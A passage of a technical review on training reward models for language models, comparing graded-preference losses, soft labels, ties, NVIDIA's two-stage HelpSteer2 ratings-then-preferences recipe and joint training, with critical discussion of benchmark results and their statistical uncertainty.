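| Likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| Likelihood, six separate thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |

The symmetric likelihood loss has the best average on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, but it scores highest in only three of the six combinations on RewardBench and four on RM-Bench. The other two ordinal methods do no better than a margin.

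Each result comes from a single training run, and another of the paper's experiments suggests how much such runs can vary. The researchers randomly moved a share of the HelpSteer2 labels up or down one grade, then trained the symmetric model again. Its RewardBench average was 84.3 with the original labels. It was 82.8, 82.9 and 80.8 with 25, 50 and 75% of the labels moved, and 84.6 with all of them moved. More noise shouldn't improve a model, so these differences of up to 3.8 points look largely accidental, though the researchers present the results as robustness to noise. The largest difference exceeds the 1.7-point lead over scaling in the table.

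The same experiment weakly suggests that RewardBench scores hardly depend on the exact strength grades. Moving a label by one step can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. A reward model can therefore do well on RewardBench even if it predicts the strength of preferences poorly.

#### Predicting the grade itself

A more direct test is whether the reward model can predict the annotators' grade. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade for about 55% of pairs and was within one grade for about 85%. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%.

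The researchers also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the older losses. On HelpSteer2, these models were within one grade for only 37 to 49% of pairs, and the researchers conclude that the model has to learn scores and thresholds together. But always predicting "equal" would also beat the older models. It would be within one grade for about 55% of HelpSteer2 pairs, because 22% have no overall preference and another 33% have a slight one. The learned model's 72.5% is a real improvement on that, but a smaller one than in the published comparison. Readers would need the same kind of baseline to judge the 85% on HelpSteer3.

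Overfitting probably explains why the older models did so badly. The researchers fitted the thresholds on pairs that those models had already trained on, where gaps tend to be wider than on new pairs. The margin model's accuracy within one grade was 77.8% on the training pairs and 48.7% on the test set.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that mistakes became smaller. When a model trained on plain preferences ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the wrong answer led by 3.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the symmetric model. Some of that reduction is a change of scale, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps all the score gaps small. Dividing each model's errors by its typical score gap would make the comparison fairer.

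### Grades as estimates of what most people prefer

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, instead treat a grade as an annotator's estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first answer. "Better" becomes 1, "the same" 0.5 and "worse" 0, with values such as 0.75 for "slightly better". The reward model then trains on these numbers with the soft-label loss.

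Their central assumption, *marginal unbiasedness*, is that the labels annotators give to a pair average out to the true share of the population that prefers the first answer, even though any individual annotator may be wrong. They compare this to a contest at an English fair, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

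Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Each row of this table satisfies the assumption:

| Available labels | Labels that annotators give | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% give 1, 20% give 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% give 1, 40% give 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 20% give 1, 80% give 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

With unlimited data, all three would lead to the same reward model, because the loss depends on the labels only through their average. With limited data, the finer labels are less noisy. Liu and colleagues formalize this with *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise, and prove that finer labels never have a higher complexity than binary ones. The proof relies on the fact that a coin flip can turn a finer label into a binary one. For a label of 0.75, the coin lands on 1 three times out of four, which adds noise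 without changing the average.

Lower complexity means a tighter upper limit on how much worse a reward model can do on new data than on its training data. The theorem doesn't quantify the gain in accuracy or imply that five labels are always better than three. It also depends on annotators being unbiased. If 80% prefer A but everyone chooses "slightly better", the average label is 0.75 however many people take part.

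Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators what each grade means, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. The right percentage is not obvious even within their own work, since their experiments use 80% and the plain-language summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* on the ICML 2025 website gives 60% as an example. The target gap is 1.10 for 75%, 1.39 for 80% and 0.41 for 60%.

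#### Testing finer labels

In the experiments, a reward model with 27 billion parameters stood in for the population. The researchers converted its scores on about 77,000 pairs into probabilities and drew labels from them, using two, three or five possible values. They then trained two small reward models five times on each kind of label. The table shows their average accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
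|---|---|---|
| Two values | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three values | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five values | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a middle value. The four kinds of label differed by only about half a percentage point on held-out pairs from the training dataset.

Because the researchers drew the labels from known probabilities, the labels satisfied the assumption automatically. The experiment therefore shows what unbiased grades could add, but not whether people's grades are unbiased. The binary labels were also very noisy, because the researchers adjusted the probabilities to fall most often between 0.6 and 0.7. A binary label drawn from such a probability picks the lower-scoring answer about a third of the time.

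Soft labels came last in Afsharrad and colleagues' comparison, even though they use the same loss. The probabilities there were guesses assigned to human grades, which may explain the difference. The loss seems to work well when the probabilities are right, but nobody has yet measured them for human annotators.

### Keeping ties instead of discarding them

A plain preference loss cannot represent ties, so developers often drop tied pairs. Llama 3's developers filtered out pairs with similar responses. Wang and colleagues removed the 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs that had no overall preference, because they considered those labels low-confidence and a possible source of noise.

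With soft labels, a tie is a pair with p = 0.5. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Ties can therefore teach a reward model which differences to ignore. If annotators see no difference between a short correct answer and a long correct one, the tie discourages the model from rewarding length.

Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the ordered pairs with ties while keeping the total at 32,768. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench (RB):

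| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RB | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Training only on ties fails because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score. Otherwise, ties improved results by one or two points on pairs from the same dataset, while RewardBench results rose in some cases and fell in others. The 75% row is the most surprising because those models saw only 8,192 ordered pairs, a quarter as many as the models in the top row, and still did slightly better on the same dataset. A developer who already has the ties faces an easier choice than the one in this experiment, since keeping them doesn't mean giving up any ordered pairs.

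These ties came from a reward model that scored the two answers about equally, but ties between human annotators can mean something else. HelpSteer2 required annotators to pick a side and dropped pairs whose closest judgements were more than two steps apart. A pair with three judgements could therefore average close to zero only if two people found one answer slightly better and the third found the other slightly better. If "slightly better" is labelled 0.75, the average label for such a pair is 0.58, and dropping the pair or treating it as an exact tie loses this weak majority.

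Afsharrad and colleagues appear to have kept the tied pairs. They trained on 8,677 HelpSteer2 pairs, compared with 6,766 for Wang and colleagues, and their model has a segment for "equal". Some of its advantage over the scaled loss could come from the additional pairs, because the scaled loss gives ties a weight of 0, so they have no effect on training.

The Rao-Kupper model from 1967 is an older way to include ties. It adds a parameter for how readily people declare a tie. Liu and colleagues consider it unsuitable for reward models because developers would have to tune that parameter and would need more parameters for more grades of preference. Ordinal regression largely resolves this objection because it learns the parameters from the data. With three possible judgements and symmetric thresholds, it is the same as the Rao-Kupper model.

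### Why a grade gives no absolute level

All of these losses depend only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the level of the scores remains as arbitrary as with plain preferences. The thresholds don't set the level, because they divide up the gaps and not the scores.

HelpSteer2 instructs annotators to choose "better" when both answers are correct and follow the instructions but one is clearer. They should also choose it when the better answer is misleading and the other is wrong. Both pairs receive a 2, although a user would be happy with either answer in the first pair and with neither in the second.

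## Training on ratings first and preferences second

In *two-stage training*, developers first train a reward model to predict ratings, then continue from the resulting weights on preferences. Wang and colleagues proposed this method in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which appeared in October 2024 and at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. Their two-stage model scored 93.7 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for ratings alone and 92.7 for preferences alone. Adjusting the finished weights raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models at the time.

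The improvement over ratings alone is not much larger than the measurement error. The experiments give better evidence that ratings help a model learn from preferences than that preferences improve a model trained on ratings.

### Collecting and filtering the preferences

The researchers wanted to compare the formats on the same prompts and answers, using annotations collected specifically for each format. They also wanted clean data, because noisy labels could hide any difference between the formats. In their earlier work, Llama 3 70B models trained on HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant or the first HelpSteer got no more than 60% of RewardBench's Chat Hard items right. The same model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings got more than 80% right.

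The annotation company Scale AI gave each pair of answers to three to five annotators, who rated both answers before choosing a graded preference. They had six options, coded from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), without a zero. The instructions allowed them to mark both answers as invalid only for pairs with egregious faults. When the criteria conflicted, following the prompt's instructions counted most, ahead of correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators also wrote a short justification.

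The researchers then removed unclear pairs with two filters. The first dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest judgements spanned more than two points. For judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. The second dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to 0. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

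Chance-corrected agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878 as the pairs were filtered. Most of that rise could come from selection. If three annotators chose among the six options at random, they would all favour the same answer in a quarter of pairs, and only those pairs would survive both filters. Three judgements favouring the same answer are never more than two points apart, so agreement among the surviving pairs would be about 0.86.

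The raw figure of 0.489 shows that real annotators weren't guessing. But the 0.878 figure covers only the pairs left after the researchers removed the hard ones, so it is a poor measure of how often people agree on which of two answers is better. The disagreement filter also depends on how many people judged a pair. With five annotators it can't remove anything, because at least three of them must favour the same answer.

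Filtering also makes the comparison between formats less exact. The ratings model trained on all of HelpSteer2, roughly 10,150 pairs of answers, 50% more than the preference model trained on. The extra pairs include those that annotators found hardest to compare.

### How the two stages work

All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta. In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on the helpfulness ratings for two passes. In the second, they trained it on the preferences for only one pass, to avoid overfitting. This pass took about 53 updates of 128 pairs each. Their best version used the scaled loss.

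One reason to begin with ratings is that a preference model built directly on a chat model starts with a high loss. A model that already predicts helpfulness can use its few updates to learn finer distinctions. Wang and colleagues compare this order to the usual training of chat models, which first imitate good answers and then learn from preferences.

In the earlier example, prompt P has two good answers, A and B, and prompt Q has two bad answers, C and D. Training on ratings gives A and B scores of 3, C a score of 1, and D a score of 0. The preference loss then raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount. If every answer had its own independent score, the average for each prompt would stay where the ratings had put it. Ideally, then, A would move ahead of B while both remained well above C and D, which neither format can guarantee alone.

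A real network doesn't preserve the averages, because every update changes weights that all the scores share, and the preference loss doesn't correct the drift. The scores of the released model, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, ended up far outside the original scale, and its model card warns users not to compare scores across prompts. The recipe therefore uses ratings to improve the ranking of answers but loses the absolute level that ratings supply.

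### Results on RewardBench

The table shows the scores for each way of training.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preferences only, plain loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Preferences only, margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Preferences only, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
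| Ratings, then plain loss | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Ratings, then margin loss | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Ratings, then scaled loss | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Reward models trained on ratings alone did about as well as those trained on preferences alone, as long as the preference loss used the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the training uses all the information in the annotations. They also say in their conference slides that the two formats can complement each other.

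The evidence that ratings and preferences are complementary is stronger for adding ratings to preferences than for the reverse. Adding a ratings stage to preference training raised the score with all three losses, by 1.2 points with the plain loss, 1.5 with the margin loss and 1.0 with the scaled loss. Adding preferences to ratings training helped only with the scaled loss, which raised the score by 0.7 points. The margin loss left the score unchanged, and the plain loss lowered it by 0.3 points.

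That 0.7-point gain also comes mostly from about ten items. The two-stage model got about three more items right than the ratings-only model in Chat and about seven more in Chat Hard. These items account for about 0.6 points because the overall score gives small categories as much weight as large ones. The two-stage model did slightly worse in Safety and somewhat better in Reasoning.

The researchers also trained models to read both answers together and name the better one. A model trained on the full written justifications as well scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The researchers suspect that comparing two answers in one step is harder to learn than scoring each separately, and they caution that the justifications were few and had no fixed form.

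### Extrapolating the weights

The last step from 93.7 to 94.1 involved no further training. The researchers used a method called ExPO, which takes the change that the preference stage made to the weights and extends it:

w = w_ratings + k (w_two-stage − w_ratings)

The factor k multiplies the change that the preference stage made to each weight, so a k of 1 gives the two-stage model as trained, and a larger k moves the weights further in the same direction. For example, if the preference stage moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.20, a k of 1.52 moves it to 0.252. A larger k could improve the model if a short training run stopped too early.

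Wang and colleagues first tried factors from 1.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1 and found that 1.6 was best. They then tried every hundredth from 1.51 to 1.69 and chose 1.52. That makes 28 models, evidently compared by their RewardBench scores, so picking the best one would probably have produced some improvement by luck alone. The chosen factor is also close to the bottom of the finer range, which suggests that the score varied irregularly between neighbouring values. A fresh test set would show how much of the 0.4-point improvement was not due to luck.

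Extrapolation raised Safety by 0.8 points and Reasoning by 1.4, lowered Chat by 0.5 and left Chat Hard unchanged. The researchers didn't apply it to the two-stage models with the plain and margin losses, because those models had not improved on the ratings model.

### Changing one part of the recipe

Wang and colleagues repeated the two-stage training with one part changed at a time and searched for good settings for each variant. None matched the original. For comparison, the ratings-only model scored 93.0.

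| Change | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7 |
| Remove prompts that overlap with RewardBench | 93.3 |
| Replace the collected preferences with converted ones | 92.9 |
| Keep the pairs with wide disagreement | 92.7 |
| Keep those pairs and use every judgement, not just the closest three | 92.3 |
| Train on preferences first and ratings second | 92.2 |

#### Converted preferences

When the second stage used preferences converted from the ratings, the model scored 92.9, no better than the ratings model it started from. This is expected, since conversion adds no information to the ratings. It also suggests that the score of 93.7 did not come merely from adding a second stage or switching to a preference loss.

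However, the collected preferences beat the converted ones only after filtering. When the researchers kept the pairs with wide disagreement, the collected preferences scored 92.7, below the 92.9 for converted preferences. Part of the advantage may therefore come from knowing which pairs annotators disagreed about, rather than from asking them to compare responses. To separate these effects, the researchers could have converted the ratings for the pairs that passed the filter, or filtered the converted pairs by how much the raters disagreed.

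The filter's effect is surprisingly large. Restoring a tenth of the pairs lowered the score by 1.0 point, more than the preference stage had added. Wang and colleagues take this as support for small, clean datasets, but it could equally mean that scores vary a lot between training runs.

#### The reversed order

Training on preferences first and ratings second gave 92.2, lower than training on either format alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the range of the scores. A model trained on preferences may score an answer −15 when its rating is 3, which makes the squared error 18², or 324. The squared error can't exceed 16 when the score is within the rating scale. The first updates would therefore move the scores back onto the scale and could damage what the network had learned.

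This explanation is plausible, but the wide range the researchers cite comes from the extrapolated two-stage model, whose scores may be more spread out than those of the model in this experiment. They also don't report trying a simple remedy, which is to scale and shift the scores to roughly between 0 and 4, without changing any ranking, before training on ratings.

The last stage of training has the most influence on the finished model, which is another reason to expect a lower score when training ends with squared error. That loss pulls the scores of equally rated answers back together, which can reduce accuracy on a test of ordering such as RewardBench.

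#### Overlapping prompts

After the researchers submitted the paper, a maintainer of RewardBench told them that 42 HelpSteer2 prompts shared at least seven consecutive words with a prompt in the benchmark. Many of the matches were only stock openings, such as a request to act as a novelist. The answers in the two datasets also came from different models, so the reward model could not have memorised which answer was better.

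Without the overlapping prompts, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a difference Wang and colleagues consider negligible. If the overlap had no effect, the 0.4 points show roughly how much the score can vary between training runs. If it did help, the original score was slightly inflated. The drop is more than half of the 0.7-point gain over ratings alone, but the ratings-only model also trained on the overlapping prompts, so its score of 93.0 might have fallen without them too.

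### Converted preferences without a reward model

The researchers also compared collected and converted preferences by training the chat model on them directly with DPO. They used the plain loss for both and the same search for good settings. The table shows the results on three common tests of chat models:

| Training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original chat model) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
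| Converted preferences | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| Collected preferences | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 compares the answer being tested with its own answer, and the score is a win rate corrected for length. The 7.8-point difference between the two kinds of preferences is more than three times its standard error, a much clearer result than any of the differences on RewardBench.

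Training on collected preferences raised the original model's AlpacaEval score by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, while training on converted preferences lowered it by 5.5. On Arena-Hard, the model did worse after training on either dataset. The experiment therefore mainly shows that training on converted preferences hurt performance on these two tests.

The advantage of collected preferences also depends on how the judge evaluates answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both rely on comparisons, while MT-Bench asks a version of GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 10. On MT-Bench the two datasets were almost level. Bansal and colleagues had found the same kind of pattern, in which preferences looked like better training data when the evaluator also compared answers. (The researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoint to report, which makes it a less independent test.)

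Length may also have contributed, because annotators preferred the shorter of two tied answers, and comparing helpfulness ratings would not reproduce that rule. The model trained on converted preferences wrote answers about 7% longer on MT-Bench. If the extra words added little, the model would score lower on a test that corrects for length.

### How certain the gain is

A score of 93.7% on 2,985 items has a standard error of roughly 0.45 points from the choice of items alone. Taking the plain average of the four categories raises this slightly, to about 0.5 points, because it gives so much weight to the 456 items in Chat Hard. A gap of 0.7 points would therefore be unremarkable.

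The gap between two models' scores is somewhat more certain than either score alone, because both models face the same items and make many of the same mistakes. Its standard error depends on how many items only one of the models gets right, which Wang and colleagues don't report. Ignoring the category weights, the standard error would be about 0.3 points with 90 such items and almost 0.5 with 200. A gain of 0.7 points would be about twice the standard error in the first case and one and a half times in the second.

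These figures treat each model as fixed before testing, but the researchers used test scores to choose it. For every set-up, they tried three learning rates and saved a checkpoint every ten updates. They took the three checkpoints with the lowest validation loss plus the last one, ran all four on RewardBench and reported the best score. A published score can therefore be the highest of 12, four for each learning rate. If those 12 scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best would be about 0.5 points above the average.

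This selection raised the scores of all the set-ups, so it doesn't by itself explain why the two-stage model scored highest. But that model probably benefited twice, because it started from a ratings model that the researchers had already selected in the same way. Extrapolation then added another round of selection. The researchers could have made the final choices using their validation set of 352 preference pairs, although it would have been noisier than RewardBench.

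Even a real difference in RewardBench scores can reflect who judged the test's answers. The best competing model at the time, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 93.8 overall and beat Wang and colleagues' model in Chat Hard by 91.4 to 85.7. Wang and colleagues compared the two models by the source of the Chat Hard items. Their model was within 2.2 points of Skywork's on items where people had decided which answer was better, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind where GPT-4 had decided. Skywork's training data included judgements by GPT-4, so its model may have learned to agree with GPT-4's judgements specifically.

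Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found fewer problems with the test's labels. They sampled 50 of the items that their ten best reward models most often got wrong and asked doctoral students in language processing to judge them again. The students' majority judgment matched RewardBench's label on 49 of the 50. Most of the remaining errors may be real mistakes by the reward models, although the sample was small and didn't focus on the items that GPT-4 had labelled.

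### Repeating the comparison with smaller models

Ahrabian and colleagues also repeated the comparison between formats. They trained 40 chat models, none with much more than 10 billion parameters, once on HelpSteer2's ratings and once on its preferences. They did not try training on both. With small models, ratings won by a wide margin. These are the RewardBench scores for five of them:

| Starting model | Ratings | Preferences |
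|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Phi-3-small, 7 billion | 72.4 | 74.1 |

The researchers say that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, which would help explain why Wang and colleagues found almost none at 70 billion parameters. The individual results don't support this very well. The gap is 15.8 points for the larger Gemma model, which had the highest score with ratings, and 8.1 for the smaller one.

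Insufficient training is a more likely reason for the low preference scores. At 64 examples per update, one pass over the preferences gave about 106 updates, while two passes over the ratings gave about 635. The preference models were weak even in Chat, the easiest category, where the Llama model scored 78.2 after training on preferences and 95.3 after training on ratings. Afsharrad and colleagues later reached a RewardBench average of 84.3 with a model of similar size trained on HelpSteer2's graded preferences, so much better results are possible with this data.

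There were other differences. Ahrabian and colleagues used the plain preference loss, which had done worst in NVIDIA's experiments. Their ratings models predicted all five attributes, and the researchers combined the predictions using the weights that best fitted the preference validation pairs, so the "ratings" column includes a little information from preferences.

If preference models of this size do train poorly without a ratings stage first, adding one should help them more than it helped the 70-billion-parameter model. A replication with small models would be cheap and would test this directly. The study also shows that combining formats has a small effect compared with other choices. With the same ratings, starting from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 instead of the base version raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 72.9 to 83.2.

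### Later reward models

*Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere language model, describes a reward model that was also trained in two stages, but the stages differ in data quality rather than format. The developers first trained on about 4 million lower-quality samples, relabelled with several existing reward models, and then on about 350,000 high-quality samples with a much lower learning rate. Both stages used preferences with soft labels, and the second included ties labelled 0.5.

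The developers made the split mainly to avoid memorisation. Performance collapsed when the model saw the same data twice, so they saved the best samples for the end instead of repeating them. Their model scored 92.7 on RewardBench. Two-stage training on HelpSteer2 avoids the same problem by using new labels in the second stage for answers that the model has already seen.

NVIDIA moved away from the recipe with its next dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released more than 40,000 annotated pairs covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Annotators again rated both answers before comparing them. But the researchers started their standard reward models from a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, instead of a ratings model, and trained them with the scaled preference loss.

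The annotation guidelines may have reduced the benefit of combining ratings and preferences. They told annotators to make each preference consistent with the helpfulness ratings and to base its strength on the difference between them. "Slightly better" was for a difference of 0 or 1 point, "better" for 1 or 2, and "much better" for 2 or more. The HelpSteer2 guidelines had no such rule. Preferences that follow the ratings this closely add little information, except where the ratings are equal.

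The same paper reports a later test of the two-stage model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench measures whether a judge can tell correct from incorrect answers in areas such as logic and mathematics. RM-Bench pairs are easy when the better answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and hard when the worse answer is.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
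|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, ratings then preferences, extrapolated | 70.7 | 92.2 | 48.0 | 66.9 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences only | 77.3 | 91.0 | 64.5 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3, English preferences only | 79.9 | 92.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual preferences only | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 69.4 |

The upper two rows compare the two-stage model with one trained only on HelpSteer2's preferences. The preference-only model did better overall on both tests and far better on the hard pairs, where the two-stage model scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Length and formatting apparently strongly influenced the scores the two-stage model gave.

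The test doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the preference-only model started from Llama 3.3 and the two-stage model from the older Llama 3.1. Extrapolation might also have made the two-stage model more sensitive to style, since it enlarges every change from the preference stage, useful or not. Testing the released model's two stages separately, before extrapolation, would show where the weakness came from. Whatever the cause, a leading score on RewardBench did not carry over to a test that controls for style.

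By May 2025, when the HelpSteer3 paper appeared, the top reward models had passed 95% on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues no longer considered the benchmark relevant for comparing them, because it left little room for improvement and contained clues that reveal the right answer. In the mathematics items, for example, the chosen answers put the result in a box and the rejected answers put it after a heading, so a reward model can score points by learning to recognise the layout.

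Seven months after it topped the table, a score of 94.1 was therefore no longer among the leading scores. Harder tests make it easier to detect differences between training recipes, but a better score on them may still not lead to a better chat model. Malik and colleagues, who built RewardBench 2, note that progress on reward model tests has not brought matching gains when developers use the models.

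## Training on ratings and preferences at the same time

In two-stage training, the scores can drift from the annotators' scale during the second stage. *Joint training* avoids this by using both kinds of annotation throughout. Developers can fit one score to both, give each format its own part of the network, or train a model that writes an assessment before it scores an answer. The first method works well in theory. The experiments with language models are harder to interpret, because most changed the data or the starting model along with the method.

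### One score fitted to both formats

The most direct approach adds the two losses together. For answers A and B with ratings s_A and s_B, where annotators prefer A, the joint loss is

(r_A − s_A)² + (r_B − s_B)² − λ log σ(r_A − r_B)

The squared errors keep each score near its rating. The last term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the number λ (lambda) sets how much it counts. If each answer has its own independent score, the loss is lowest when

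r_A = s_A + (λ/2) σ(r_B − r_A)

r_B = s_B − (λ/2) σ(r_B − r_A)

The preference raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, so the pair's average stays where the ratings put it. The shift gets smaller as A's lead grows, because it scales with σ(r_B − r_A), the probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice.

In the running example, annotators give both A and B a rating of 3 but prefer A. They rate C 1 and D 0, and prefer C. The table shows the best scores for several values of λ.

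| λ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.02 | 2.98 | 1.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 2.80 | 1.11 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 3.82 | 2.18 | 1.55 | −0.55 |
| 100 | 4.68 | 1.32 | 2.31 | −1.31 |

With λ = 1, A scores higher than B, and both good answers stay well above both bad ones. With λ = 100, the order within each prompt is still right, but the bad answer C scores higher than the good answer B. C overtakes B once λ passes about 26.

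In this example, any λ above zero, however small, puts A ahead of B. But a real network can't set each score separately, and its prediction errors could easily cancel out a lead of 0.05.

The effect of setting λ to 1 also depends on the implementation. If developers average the squared error over answers and the preference loss over pairs, preferences get twice as much weight as in the formula above, because each pair contains two answers.

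### Matching the two scales

The two losses also need to use the same score scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 1 point means that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer. If 90% of them prefer an answer rated 1 point higher, the rating loss is minimized at a lead of 1 and the preference loss at a lead of 2.20. More data won't remove this mismatch, and training on the joint loss will produce a lead between the two.

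Changing the rating scale changes the balance too. On a scale from 0 to 100, A and B would both be rated 75, and a λ of 1 would barely move them, to 75.2 and 74.8. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same λ would move them from 0.75 to 0.95 and 0.55. It would also raise C from 0.25 to 0.43, close to B.

Developers can correct the mismatch with a scale factor β inside the preference loss:

−log σ(β(r_A − r_B))

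With β = 2.2, a 1-point lead corresponds to 90% agreement, and the two losses have the same target. β can also be learned from the data. But if the model already ranks almost every training pair correctly, the learned β can keep growing, for the same reason that score gaps keep widening in a plain Bradley-Terry model.

The right factor varies greatly between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter models. Skywork-Reward, which learned from preferences, typically scored two answers 4 to 10 points apart, while ArmoRM, whose scores are built from ratings, typically scored them 0.02 to 0.10 points apart. Adding the two models' scores without rescaling them would leave ArmoRM with almost no influence on the total.

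### When the annotations conflict

Suppose annotators give C a rating of 1 and D a rating of 0 but prefer D. With λ = 1, the best scores are 0.70 for C and 0.30 for D. The reward model's scores keep the order of the ratings, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.40.

When the preference conflicts with the ratings, it determines which answer scores higher only if λ is more than twice the difference between the ratings. A λ above 2 can therefore reverse a difference of 1 point, and a λ above 4 can reverse a difference of 2. λ also controls how far apart equally rated answers score, and the best value for that purpose may be wrong for resolving conflicts.

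Grades of preference strength could help. Developers could multiply λ by the grade, as in the scaled loss. With λ = 1, a "much better" would then count as 3 and overturn a 1-point difference in ratings, while a "slightly better" would not.

When Bansal and colleagues had one group of people rate answers and another group compare them, the ratings and comparisons favored opposite answers in 14.2% of pairs. Such conflicts should be rarer in HelpSteer2, where the same people did both. In either case, a compromise such as 0.70 and 0.30 hides the conflict. Separate outputs for ratings and preferences would preserve it.

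### Separate outputs on a shared network

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds the same two losses with equal weight, but uses each loss to train a separate output. A shared network turns the prompt and answer into a vector. One set of weights converts the vector into a preference score, and another converts it into ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. Ratings and preferences influence each other only through the shared network, so the preference score doesn't have to fit the rating scale. The two datasets don't need to contain the same answers.

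The disadvantage is that the preference score again has an arbitrary level, because only the Bradley-Terry loss sets its final weights. Developers can use the preference score alone, the average of the attribute ratings, or the average of these two scores. The last option brings back the problem of scale. If two answers differ by 5 points in preference score and 1 point in average rating, the preference score largely determines the result. The researchers found that this combined score did about as well as the preference score alone, possibly in part because of an imbalance like this.

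They offer a theorem as their explanation. Under certain conditions,

average rating ≥ c × preference score − ε

where c and ε are constants, so a high preference score guarantees a certain level of predicted ratings. How useful this is depends on ε. The theorem assumes that the network's vectors have a limited length, which also limits both outputs. An inequality of this form then holds for any c, provided ε is large enough. With c = 0.5 and ε = 2, for example, a preference score of 6 guarantees an average rating of only 1.

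#### Testing the shared network

The experiment is more informative. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, plus HelpSteer2's ratings for answers that appeared in both datasets. They tested it with best-of-n selection from up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a different source than the training data. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences for that source, graded the selected answers.

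Averaging the scores of a preference model and a separately trained ratings model gave worse results than using the preference model alone, which the researchers attribute to the ratings model being weak. When the two were trained jointly with a shared network, both the preference score and the combined score beat all the baselines, including the preference model. This is a fair test of adding ratings to preferences, although another reward model, rather than people, did the grading. The researchers also report that a 7-billion-parameter version beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline, but the two models differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of joint training.

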